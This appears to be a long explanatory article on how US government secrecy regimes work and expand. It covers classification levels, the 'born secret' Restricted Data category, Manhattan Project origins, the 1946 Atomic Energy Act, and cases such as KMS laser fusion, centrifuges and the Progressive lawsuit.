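# Why government secrecy spreads and persists, and what it does to the understanding of new technology

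## What a secrecy regime is and how classification works

Government secrecy is a state's deliberate withholding of information from foreign rivals, its own citizens or most of its own officials. Rulers have always kept military and diplomatic secrets, but large permanent bureaucracies for managing them are much newer. The American state had almost no framework for secrecy until the 1940s and then improvised one, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of scholarly reviews of a single book on the subject. Much of the improvising took place in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the same period, officials who had once guarded particular facts began to treat whole classes of knowledge as secret, according to *Loose Talk* (2021) by the historian of science Steven Shapin.

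Scholars of secrecy want to know why these arrangements, once in place, tend to cover more information and release little of it, and why governments have sometimes cut them back anyway. Most of what they have learned comes from studying nuclear weapons, and much of their vocabulary comes from Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science at Stevens Institute of Technology. The roundtable reviews his book *Restricted Data* (2021).

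### The three parts of a secrecy regime

Wellerstein defines a secrecy regime as "a bundle of thoughts, activities, and organizations" meant to put secrecy into practice, so that some people know a thing and others do not. He explained these three parts more fully in his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues than in his book, where he avoided theory for the sake of general readers.

The thoughts, which Wellerstein calls the rhetoric of secrecy, are the reasons people give for secrecy and the fears and hopes behind them. Some of these reasons don't concern an enemy. One aim of wartime secrecy, for example, was to keep Congress from learning about the Manhattan Project and shutting it down. The reasons also determine what counts as secret, and they change over time. Wellerstein lists the hope that Nazi scientists would not think about nuclear chain reactions, then the arms race with the Soviet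 Union, and later fears of nuclear terrorism.

The practices are whatever people do to act on those reasons. In 1947 the United States had very few atomic bombs, and that fact was itself secret. David Lilienthal, first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, therefore left the number out of a document he was presenting to the president and recited it from memory. Most practices are more routine, such as fences, safes, code names, background checks, press censorship and hidden budgets. Deliberately spreading false information is also a secrecy practice.

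The institutions are the organisations that standardise the reasons and practices, enforce them, and keep them going when individuals leave. Wellerstein's example is the position of the official censor. In the archives he often found people inside the system who shared outside critics' worries about secrecy. They applied the rules anyway, because breaking them could mean losing their jobs, going to prison, or seeing less charitable people take over their agency.

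Wellerstein concedes that an institution is arguably one more practice. He separates the two because institutions give secrecy its momentum, which makes the scheme useful for explaining why secrecy persists. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed one of the original reasons for atomic secrecy, but the guards, stamps and offices remained and could be used for the next one. Wellerstein calls the scheme "only one way to slice up this history", and it is a way of sorting evidence, not a source of predictions that a historian could test.

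### Ordinary classification

The United States has two legal systems of secrecy. The larger one, national security classification, rests on executive orders, which are directives a president issues to government agencies without a vote in Congress. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first classification order in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents have replaced one another's rules. Barack Obama set the current rules in 2009 in *Executive Order 13526*, which federal regulations still cited in August 2026.

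Classification starts with a judgment about harm. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and people they name in writing have original classification authority, which lets them classify information that nobody has yet classified. To do so, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that she could reasonably expect from its disclosure. The government must also own, produce or control the information, and the information must fall into one of eight subject areas, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources, foreign relations and scientific matters that bear on national security.

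The expected damage then fixes the level:

- Confidential, for damage to the national security.
- Secret, for serious damage.
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

The order does not define how these phrases differ, so much depends on the judgment of the person deciding. If she has significant doubt about the need to classify, she must not classify, and if she is unsure of the level, she must choose the lower one. She may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. She must also set a date for the secrecy to end. If she cannot name an earlier one, the default is ten years, which she may extend to twenty-five for sensitive material. The rules allow longer terms for the identities of human intelligence sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

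Original decisions of this kind make up a tiny share of all classification decisions. Most are derivative, which means that someone who summarises, paraphrases or quotes classified material in a new document must carry over the old marking. This requires training but no original classification authority. The person may work from an earlier document or from a classification guide, a manual that lists which facts about a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. According to Shapin, American officials made 53,425 original decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones in 2015, or nearly a thousand derivative decisions for each original one. Both numbers had fallen by the time he wrote.

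To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which means that an agency has investigated him and found him eligible. He must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which is a finding that his work requires the particular information. A Top Secret clearance is therefore not enough by itself to give someone access to a Top Secret document. Agencies can restrict access further through special access programmes, which add their own entry rules for a small group of people. Giving each cleared person only the information his task requires is called compartmentalization, and the Manhattan Project relied on it heavily. Shapin reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working towards an atomic weapon.

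### Restricted Data

Different rules apply to nuclear information. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a president cannot abolish it by order. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction*, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government removes them.

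Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, whereas ordinary classification depends on the damage that disclosure is expected to cause. New information that fits the definition counts as secret until a Department of Energy official has ruled on it, so lawyers call it "born secret." The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can also declare a private researcher's findings to be Restricted Data, but must do so in writing, and the department must publish a notice of the decision.

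The modern nuclear system is less absolute than the definition suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires the official who rules on new information to find also that its release would pose an undue risk to defence and security. The official must consider whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group to build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. He starts from listed presumptions that basic science and civilian power reactors are generally open and that detailed weapon designs, even for long-retired weapons, are generally secret. If there is significant doubt, he cannot classify the information, just as under the presidential order. Both systems therefore involve judgments of harm, but they differ in the status of information while officials decide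 and in how it is later released.

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move a fact out of the Restricted Data category if it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the military has deployed a weapon, and if ordinary safeguards would protect it well enough. They usually do this so that the armed forces can handle the information more easily. Releasing it to the public is no easier than before, because both departments have to agree.

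| | National security classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| What brings information in | An official's finding of expected damage | Its subject, with a later ruling on risk |
| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's |
| Who can release it | The agency that classified it | The Department of Energy, jointly with Defense for military uses |
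| End date | Normally within 25 years | None |

### One document, from draft to release

In a hypothetical case from March 2012, an Air Force analyst drafts a ten-page memorandum on how a missile's guidance system behaves in extreme cold. She has no original classification authority, but she doesn't need it because she is working from two existing reports. One is Secret until 2019. The other dates from early 2012, and a general with original authority has made it Secret until 2037 because an enemy could exploit the temperature at which the guidance fails. The analyst marks each paragraph as Secret or unclassified, puts the overall level on the front, gives her name and lists both sources. She has to use the later of the two end dates, so her memorandum is Secret until 2037, even if nearly all of its classified content comes from the report that is Secret only until 2019.

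A colleague with a Secret clearance asks to read the memorandum, and she agrees because he maintains the same missile. She would have to refuse a payroll officer with a Top Secret clearance, because he does not need the memorandum for his job. A leak does not lift classification, so if a newspaper then obtained and printed the memorandum, the colleague would still have to treat his copy as secret.

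The memorandum can become public in several ways. A cleared reader who thinks the marking is improper may challenge it and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A historian may request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records, or may ask for a declassification review under the presidential order. The Air Force then reviews the text, blacks out whatever still meets the standard for classification, and releases the rest. If nobody asks, the classification ends automatically in 2037 unless the Air Force obtains an exemption. To get one, it must give notice at least a year ahead, explain why the information still needs protection, and propose a new date, and the panel can refuse.

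Now suppose the analyst adds one sentence from a weapons laboratory's report on how cold affects a component of the warhead, and that sentence is Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she may keep the memorandum as a working paper for up to 180 days, but someone with special training in classifying that subject has to review it before it becomes final or leaves her office. The final version carries a warning that cites the Atomic Energy Act. It has no declassification date, and it stays classified when 2037 arrives, because documents containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically. The historian's request now has to go to the Department of Energy as well, whose reviewers may well release nearly all ten pages and black out the one sentence.

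The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Management of Restricted Data* requires the department to review its classification guides at least every five years, even without a request. The department can declassify the fact about the warhead component during such a review, but somebody must still read the memorandum before the public can have it.

### Who studies secrecy, and from what evidence

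Wellerstein works from declassified government files, interviews and records that he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In a review that Wellerstein collected in *Reviews of Restricted Data*, Benjamin Wilson of Harvard University credits him with years of digging in government archives. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, has used official counts of classified pages to estimate how much knowledge is kept from the public. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist and senator from New York, chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997 and drew on what the agencies disclosed about their own systems.

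Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia, uses computers to analyse millions of declassified documents for patterns in what officials withhold. Sam Lebovic of George Mason University wrote *State of Silence* (2023), a history of the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors use against people who disclose defence secrets. The main comparative work on the Soviet Union is a 2021 article by Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, on how secrecy affected who knew what in Soviet society.

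Historians who write from outside the government see only what it has released. Wellerstein said in an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (D'Agostino 2021) that he never wanted a clearance, because he saw no value in knowing things he could not share. Official historians such as Richard Hewlett, who wrote the Atomic Energy Commission's history of itself, worked inside the government, but under pressures that university scholars do not face.

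Censored passages sometimes hide little of importance. An agency once sent Wellerstein two copies of the same classification guide that two reviewers had censored differently, and he could sometimes recover the full text by combining them. He told D'Agostino that most of what the censors had removed was boring, like the dimensions of a nozzle. This is decent evidence about the guides he has seen but weaker evidence about secrets in general, because he says officials have reviewed only a small fraction of classified records for release.

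Released records also cover the distant past better than recent decades. In his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein acknowledged that his book shifts from internal documents in its early chapters to more public sources in its later ones. Accounts of how American secrecy began are therefore better supported than accounts of how it has worked since the 1980s.

The literature also covers some countries much more fully than others. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues judge that historians are still far from fully explaining the Soviet nuclear secrecy regime, which had its own origins in Stalin's distrust of the West and in scientists' determination not to lose an arms race. It is often hard to tell whether a pattern found in American files reflects state secrecy in general or American law and politics.

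## How wartime secrecy became permanent law

The people who set up American nuclear secrecy, even the military planners, expected most of it to end soon after the war, Wellerstein told Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). But by August 1946 federal law required it, with a possible death sentence for disclosures meant to injure the United States.

In his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein argues that people made the real choices in the early years and that those choices determined which options were available later. Social scientists call this path dependence. Testing this explanation requires knowing what people chose between 1939 and 1946 and what else they might have done.

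### Szilard's campaign for silence

Scientists made the first attempt at nuclear secrecy on their own initiative. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, before anyone knew of a process that could produce one. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he also proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

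In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, it might start a self-sustaining chain reaction and even an explosion. Szilard, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

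On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only one besides Columbia's doing the crucial experiment. He said he might cable later if American physicists agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

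The Columbia group had just found the same thing. German troops had entered what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi disliked this but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. When he saw the French paper, he argued that there was no secret left. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

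Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist with a friend on Joliot's team, then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, went along, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

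Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and American press reports had misled them into thinking that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

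Weart thinks the campaign nearly succeeded. That may be generous, since Badash (1986) points out that it was already common knowledge that a bomb had come closer. But the French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, so delaying its publication might have mattered.

In April 1940 the government's uranium committee still would not impose secrecy, and a Navy admiral who was observing suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard, who had already withheld a paper of his own on reactors, now asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the measurement secret. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon.

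The war in Europe and one awkward publication settled the matter. In June 1940, as France was falling, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection to fission published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired, which would circulate sensitive ones privately and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, about eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

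### From the scientists to the Army

The government took over this system gradually. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee to bring new science to the armed forces. Its members were mostly civilian experts, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and many officers doubted that academics could keep secrets. To win their trust, the committee's members took oaths of allegiance, its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and it followed the stricter rule wherever Army and Navy procedures differed. It also adopted compartmentalization.

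Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that civilian science administrators introduced compartmentalization before the Army did. Manhattan Project scientists later complained about it as an Army imposition. The secretary of the civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, later judged that it had not needed such rigid rules, though they had probably made the armed services more willing to share information. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which absorbed the committee in 1941, copied the rules, and the Army expanded them after it took charge of the bomb project in June 1942.

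General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, combined these rules with background checks and many other measures. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the colour of a badge showed how much its wearer could know. Inference (2021), in a review of Wellerstein's book, lists the colours:

- White gave access to secret technical information on a need-to-know basis.
- Red was for technicians and secretaries, who could learn a good deal but only within their own jobs.
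- Blue was for clerks and warehouse workers, who could see names and schedules but nothing technical.
- Yellow let guards enter the technical areas without being told anything classified.

The Army put the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories in remote places, gave them code names, and for a time denied that Los Alamos existed. Officials hid the project's budget to avoid accounting for it, and they spread false information among the public and the project's own workers. From 1943 the Office of Censorship, a wartime agency, asked newspapers not to print details about "atom smashing" or atomic energy. It could not punish editors who refused, but anyone inside the project who talked risked prosecution under the Espionage Act.

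Much of wartime secrecy was improvised. In 1942 a Cornell physicist wrote "secret" by hand on every page of a long report, then added at the end, "we need a stamp". But most of these practices would work against any outsider, so officials could keep using them as their reasons for secrecy changed.

Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany. Project officials also wanted to keep Congress from cancelling the work, and Groves later told Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to newspapers, allied governments and legislators than at catching spies. As the project neared completion, the Army wanted to surprise Japan. These aims overlapped, but after August 1945 the main reason for secrecy was the Soviet Union.

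Classification continued after the war ended. In November 1945 the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, issued a security manual covering all aspects of classification. According to Quist, the manual's lowest classification level was for "relatively unimportant" administrative and technical matters.

### The Smyth Report

Groves also planned what the public would learn. He had Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, write a technical history of the project. It is dated 1 July 1945, about two weeks before the first test explosion, and the government released it three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

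Groves probably wanted the Smyth Report to account for the enormous sums he had spent. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that the government also meant to satisfy curious physicists and journalists, and to show the project's scientists how much they could safely say. The historians Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, writing in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, add that officials hoped to give people enough information to stop them demanding more.

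Smyth wrote at length about physics because it was less secret than the engineering, which left many readers with a misleading idea of what the bomb's secret was. He barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium and left out implosion, the method the Nagasaki bomb used to compress its plutonium core. Fearing a leak, Groves kept the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, off the printed covers and told staff to add it with a rubber stamp just before distribution, but in the rush they stamped almost none of them.

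The release was both an exception to the secrecy system and part of it, because it showed the project's scientists the limits of what they could disclose. In November 1945, senior project scientists proposed a regular procedure for releasing more information, in which reviewers would check wartime research against written guides. The Army set up a Declassification Office as a stopgap to do this because Congress was taking so long to pass a law. Agencies still use recognisably the same procedure.

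### How Restricted Data entered the law

In October 1945 President Truman asked Congress to legislate quickly. He admitted that restricting scientific communication "may seem drastic and far-reaching" but argued that the bomb involved forces too dangerous for the usual ideas to apply. Many former project scientists replied that there was "no secret to be kept". They argued that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, so secrecy would delay them only a little while seriously harming American science.

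Congress first considered the May-Johnson bill, which the Army supported. Bush and Groves testified at House Military Affairs Committee hearings on 9 October, but a senator held up the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which became the basis for civilian control.

McMahon's first draft would have left much more in the open. It distinguished basic scientific information, which anyone could share, from related technical information, which the government could restrict. According to Quist, the distinction disappeared mainly because it was hard to say where basic science ended, and because news in early 1946 of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States strengthened the fear in Congress that the Espionage Act was too weak. Congress concluded that atomic weapons, power and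 science were largely inseparable, and it controlled information about all three.

Truman signed the final version of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. The Act gave Restricted Data nearly the same scope it has today, starting with "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". It excepted only data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming defence and security.

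A five-member civilian commission replaced the Army, but Congress kept the Army's strict controls and in one respect extended them. During the war, Wellerstein writes, officials had assumed that nuclear secrecy covered only what government employees produced. The Act's phrase "all data" had no such limit, and the Act did not make clear whether it included the work of private scientists. The wording also allowed the "born secret" reading, which could in principle apply even to scientists in allied countries, as Harris points out in *How nuclear information has been hidden* (2021).

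Some clauses carried the wartime organisation into peacetime. The commission took over the Manhattan District's factories, contracts and technical information. People the District had already cleared could keep their access while the FBI investigated them afresh.

Congress also told the commission to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, since scientific progress depended on a free exchange of ideas. It banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy, but only until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against the bomb existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the wartime project, and caused a serious rift with Britain.

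### How open the alternatives were

Path dependence accounts better for the survival of wartime practices than for the Restricted Data clause. Three organisations in succession used compartmentalization, although the first had adopted it mainly to impress sceptical officers. The same people, clearances and files then moved to the commission. Quist adds that so many leading academics had done secret work during the war that peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they once would have.

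But not every wartime arrangement lasted. The government disbanded the Office of Censorship when the war ended, and American newspapers went back to printing what they liked. The Restricted Data clause was new in 1946. McMahon had first proposed a narrower rule, and Congress might have kept more of it without the spy scandal, although drafters would still have had to separate science from technology.

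International control was the most ambitious alternative. Bohr had proposed it in 1944, and Szilard, who had once campaigned for silence, was among the Chicago scientists who favored it, arguing that nobody could keep the ideas behind the bomb secret, according to CERN Courier. In September 1945 Bush warned Truman that the choice was between a secret arms race and international collaboration. He thought that sharing science would give away little, because the real secret was in the details of building the bombs and the manufacturing processes. Wellerstein told Grace that the idea was common even among military men until relations with the Soviet Union soured.

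In his book, however, Wellerstein assumes that no workable system of international control could have emerged. Lebovic and Mistry object that he dismisses the possibility too quickly, partly because he concentrates on Bohr, who was a poor advocate for it. They note that officials chose secrecy before anyone knew the bomb would work, and conclude that this choice came more from political assumptions than from the technology. They also argue that trying to keep the bomb secret helped worsen relations with Moscow. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduced the roundtable, thinks the Soviet Union was very unlikely to support international control so early. Stalin had his own reasons for secrecy, and Soviet scientists did not begin calling for nuclear weapons to be abolished until the 1960s.

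Rindzevičiūtė makes the stronger argument about a treaty on international control, because Lebovic and Mistry do not show that Stalin would have accepted one. But Congress could have left basic science outside the Act without Stalin's consent, as McMahon had first proposed. A less secretive American law was therefore more realistic than international control.

David Lilienthal's chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission tested how much openness the Act would allow. He favoured public debate when he took office and wanted to narrow what the commission kept secret. Jonathan Hunt of the US Naval War College, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks he was never likely to succeed, and notes that the first report of the Committee on Declassification was itself classified. Lilienthal also had to answer to a suspicious congressional committee. He then faced the first Soviet nuclear test in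 1949, the exposure of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos, and leaks from the government's debate about the hydrogen bomb. Existing institutions made reform difficult, but these shocks were much of the reason it failed.

Congress revised the Act in 1954, when President Eisenhower wanted to promote civilian nuclear power, but kept the Restricted Data category. Hunt notes that the commission went on to declassify far more than Lilienthal's generation of reformers had imagined. For a 1955 conference in Geneva, it released enough studies to help fill sixteen volumes.

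## How the definition of a secret widens

In 1940, Szilard asked Fermi to keep one measurement secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered whole subjects, including data that nobody had discovered yet, so new findings in those subjects became secret without anyone having to add them to a list.

Suppose an agency had made a list of fifty secret facts in 1946. Ten years later the list would still have fifty entries unless an official had changed it. Now suppose the agency had instead made a whole subject secret, when people knew fifty facts about it. If researchers discovered ten more facts each year and officials released four, the subject would contain 110 secrets after ten years, even though nobody had decided to expand it.

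The numbers are invented, but Restricted Data works roughly this way. Officials' classification guides do list particular facts, but new information on the subject starts out secret. Quist points out that the Act let officials take information out of the category but not put it in. Information therefore stayed secret unless an official removed it. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a Department of Energy contractor, thought the words "born classified" gave classifiers "unanswerable authority".

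The category of secret information grows because officials release information more slowly than researchers produce it, and they have reasons to do so. When someone outside the government starts working on a secret subject, officials must either release that area or claim the work as secret. They cannot take back a release, as the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, notes of the Energy Department's large disclosures in the 1990s. If a release later helps another state build a weapon, people will blame whoever approved it. If officials claim the work, most of the immediate burden falls on the researcher, and they can still release it later. Claiming the work is therefore usually safer for officials, whether or not it is better for the country.

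Ordinary classification gives officials less room to make private research secret. President Carter's 1978 order, which the House Committee on Government Operations quoted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), barred them from classifying private research unless it drew on classified information the researcher had already seen or the government acquired a property interest in it. (A separate law let agencies impose secrecy on private patent applications.) The Atomic Energy Act had no such exception for private research.

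Officials sometimes used the Act less broadly than its wording allowed. During the debate over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950, President Truman secretly ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to silence scientists with government ties. The commission enforced this in part by burning thousands of copies of an issue of *Scientific American* with an article by the physicist Hans Bethe. But Wellerstein found in the commission's internal records that it disliked the order and tried to overturn it. It eventually disavowed any attempt to police "secrets" in the private sphere and concentrated on scientists who worked with it. This compromise was easiest to keep while few people outside the government worked on sensitive subjects.

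### Laser fusion at KMS Industries

Nuclear fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun and in hydrogen bombs. Governments declassified most research on fusion for peaceful power in 1958. Ten years later the commission sent Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. He learned there that French, Italian and Soviet groups were trying to heat fusion fuel with lasers.

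Brueckner then used government money to simulate on a computer what a laser would do to a small sphere of fuel. He told Wellerstein in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) that he had not expected an implosion. But in the simulation, the laser boiled off the sphere's surface, and the resulting pressure crushed the fuel inside and produced many neutrons, a sign of fusion.

This result moved Brueckner's work from an open subject to a secret one. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969) treated heating a uniform mass with a focused source of energy as unclassified. Compression was more sensitive because hydrogen bombs also compress their fusion fuel. Brueckner knew that from consulting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. He told Wellerstein that the bomb had not been foremost in his mind, but accepted that once he saw how well the design worked, he must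 have been aware of some overlap.

Brueckner took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a former physics professor who ran KMS Industries. They hoped to generate cheap power and get rich. By Brueckner's account, the commission's director of classification advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. In October 1969, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), officials ordered both men to stop work immediately.

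Neither man knew that John Nuckolls, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had been working on laser fusion since 1960. Livermore had paused the project in 1961 to concentrate on weapons tests but kept the idea secret. Officials suspected that Brueckner was trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor, and a Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner thought he was the first to have it. He could not have checked, and in 2008 he still wasn't sure that the laboratories had done the earlier work. Wellerstein notes that Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, was certain they had.

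The commission chose to claim Brueckner's work rather than release the whole area, which would have drawn attention to its connection with hydrogen bombs. In early 1970 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, allowed KMS to continue as long as it treated the work as classified. That July the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) classified as Secret Restricted Data any "theoretical calculations or experiments" that used lasers to implode materials to high compression. The rule covered a kind of work, so it applied to results nobody had yet obtained and to calculations a physicist might do without government data.

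Siegel responded by telling newspapers that he had an important technology and that the government was trying to silence him. Officials threatened Brueckner with jail. Then, in May 1972, they let Nuckolls speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and in September he and his colleagues published a basic description in *Nature*. Inverse, a science news site, credits Brueckner's patent applications with prompting the release.

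KMS lost much of its commercial advantage because anyone could now work from the published description. Brueckner had received no warning, and he was upset that Nuckolls could print things that classification had stopped Brueckner from saying. Wellerstein writes in his book, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". The 1972 release fits, since officials chose who would speak and how much he would say, but it is harder to show that they meant to damage KMS.

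Important details of Livermore's laser fusion experiments and models stayed secret until the Energy Department decided to release some of them in December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Researchers in Japan and Germany were among those who had been waiting to see them.

Secrecy probably did not deprive the world of a new source of power. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The first inertial confinement fusion experiment in 1974* acknowledges that KMS produced fusion neutrons in May 1974, several months before Livermore's first such experiment. But Brueckner's early calculations had underestimated the laser energy needed for a self-sustaining burn by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left KMS in 1974, and Siegel died in 1975 after having a stroke while asking Congress for support.

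Looking back, Brueckner described the commission as strict but fair and thought it had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein comments that the letters from the time give a different impression. Brueckner may have been calmer about it later partly because he continued to work with the government laboratories. Still, his own estimate of the delay makes it hard to argue that classification ruined KMS.

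The case is evidence of how officials respond when private work reaches a secret subject. It does not test the born secret doctrine at its broadest, because Brueckner had seen classified bomb designs before he began. Even Carter's later order might have allowed officials to classify his work under ordinary rules.

### Gas centrifuges and the 2001 decision

Gas centrifuges raised a similar problem, except that much of the outside work took place abroad. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter isotope, which sustains a chain reaction, separates from the heavier one. The same machine can make fuel for power plants or material for bombs.

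Officials had good reason to worry about gas centrifuges. By about 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors feared that a determined country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The archive, which collects declassified documents at George Washington University, published a report in which a contractor thought a small hidden plant "would not be too difficult" to build, although a country would first have to solve some complex technical problems.

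The commission had already declassified some of its centrifuge findings and now began tightening its controls. But West German and Dutch engineers were developing centrifuges commercially, without classification, and Brazil had bought several machines years earlier. The National Security Archive recounts that American officials worried their own secrecy would be irrelevant if the European work stayed open.

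Michael Falcone, a historian at Harvard, notes in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that American administrators tried to get Germany and the Netherlands to apply Restricted Data rules. Once officials had claimed a subject at home, they had a reason to seek control over it elsewhere, because a single open programme abroad could undo much of the benefit of secrecy.

American companies wanted to develop centrifuges too. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes centrifuges and laser fusion as fields where commercial researchers, from the 1960s on, came up against some of the government's most closely guarded secrets. Centrifuge technology was still Restricted Data in the mid-1970s, when the Ford administration was considering proposals for private enrichment plants.

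The government has continued to use its power over private nuclear research, though apparently not often. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Energy Department decided in 2001 that SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, contained privately generated Restricted Data. When the group reviewed Wellerstein's book twenty years later, it still described that decision as the most recent use of this power.

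The group calls the power "constitutionally questionable", but it also argued, along with other arms control advocates, that SILEX carried unusual proliferation risks that weighed against adopting it. So a person can believe that a technology is dangerous and still doubt that the government should be able to make private work on it secret.

The department also declassified some historical data on enrichment centrifuges, partly because of independent research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. R. Scott Kemp of MIT had already published the data in 2009, so keeping the government's copy secret protected much less.

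### The *Progressive* case

The most direct test of the born secret doctrine involved Howard Morland, a journalist and activist who had little training in physics and had never worked with classified information. He wanted to show how a hydrogen bomb worked because he thought nuclear secrecy protected the weapons establishment from democratic scrutiny.

Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, the physicist who worked out the bomb's key design idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. He put together an illustrated explanation for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Wilson writes that the drawings were accurate enough for the government to sue Morland, his editors and the publisher to block the article.

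In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction that barred publication while the case continued. This was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

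The government argued that Morland's article contained Restricted Data even though he had no clearance and had used public sources. Under this argument, individually harmless facts could form a secret when someone combined them. The Act's phrase "all data" allowed this reading.

To suppress Morland's information, officials had to say how accurate and dangerous it was, as Falcone points out in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues. Before the lawsuit, a reader would have had to guess whether an amateur had got the design right. Wilson asks whether the design had really been a secret if Morland could discover it, and whether the government gave it away by suing.

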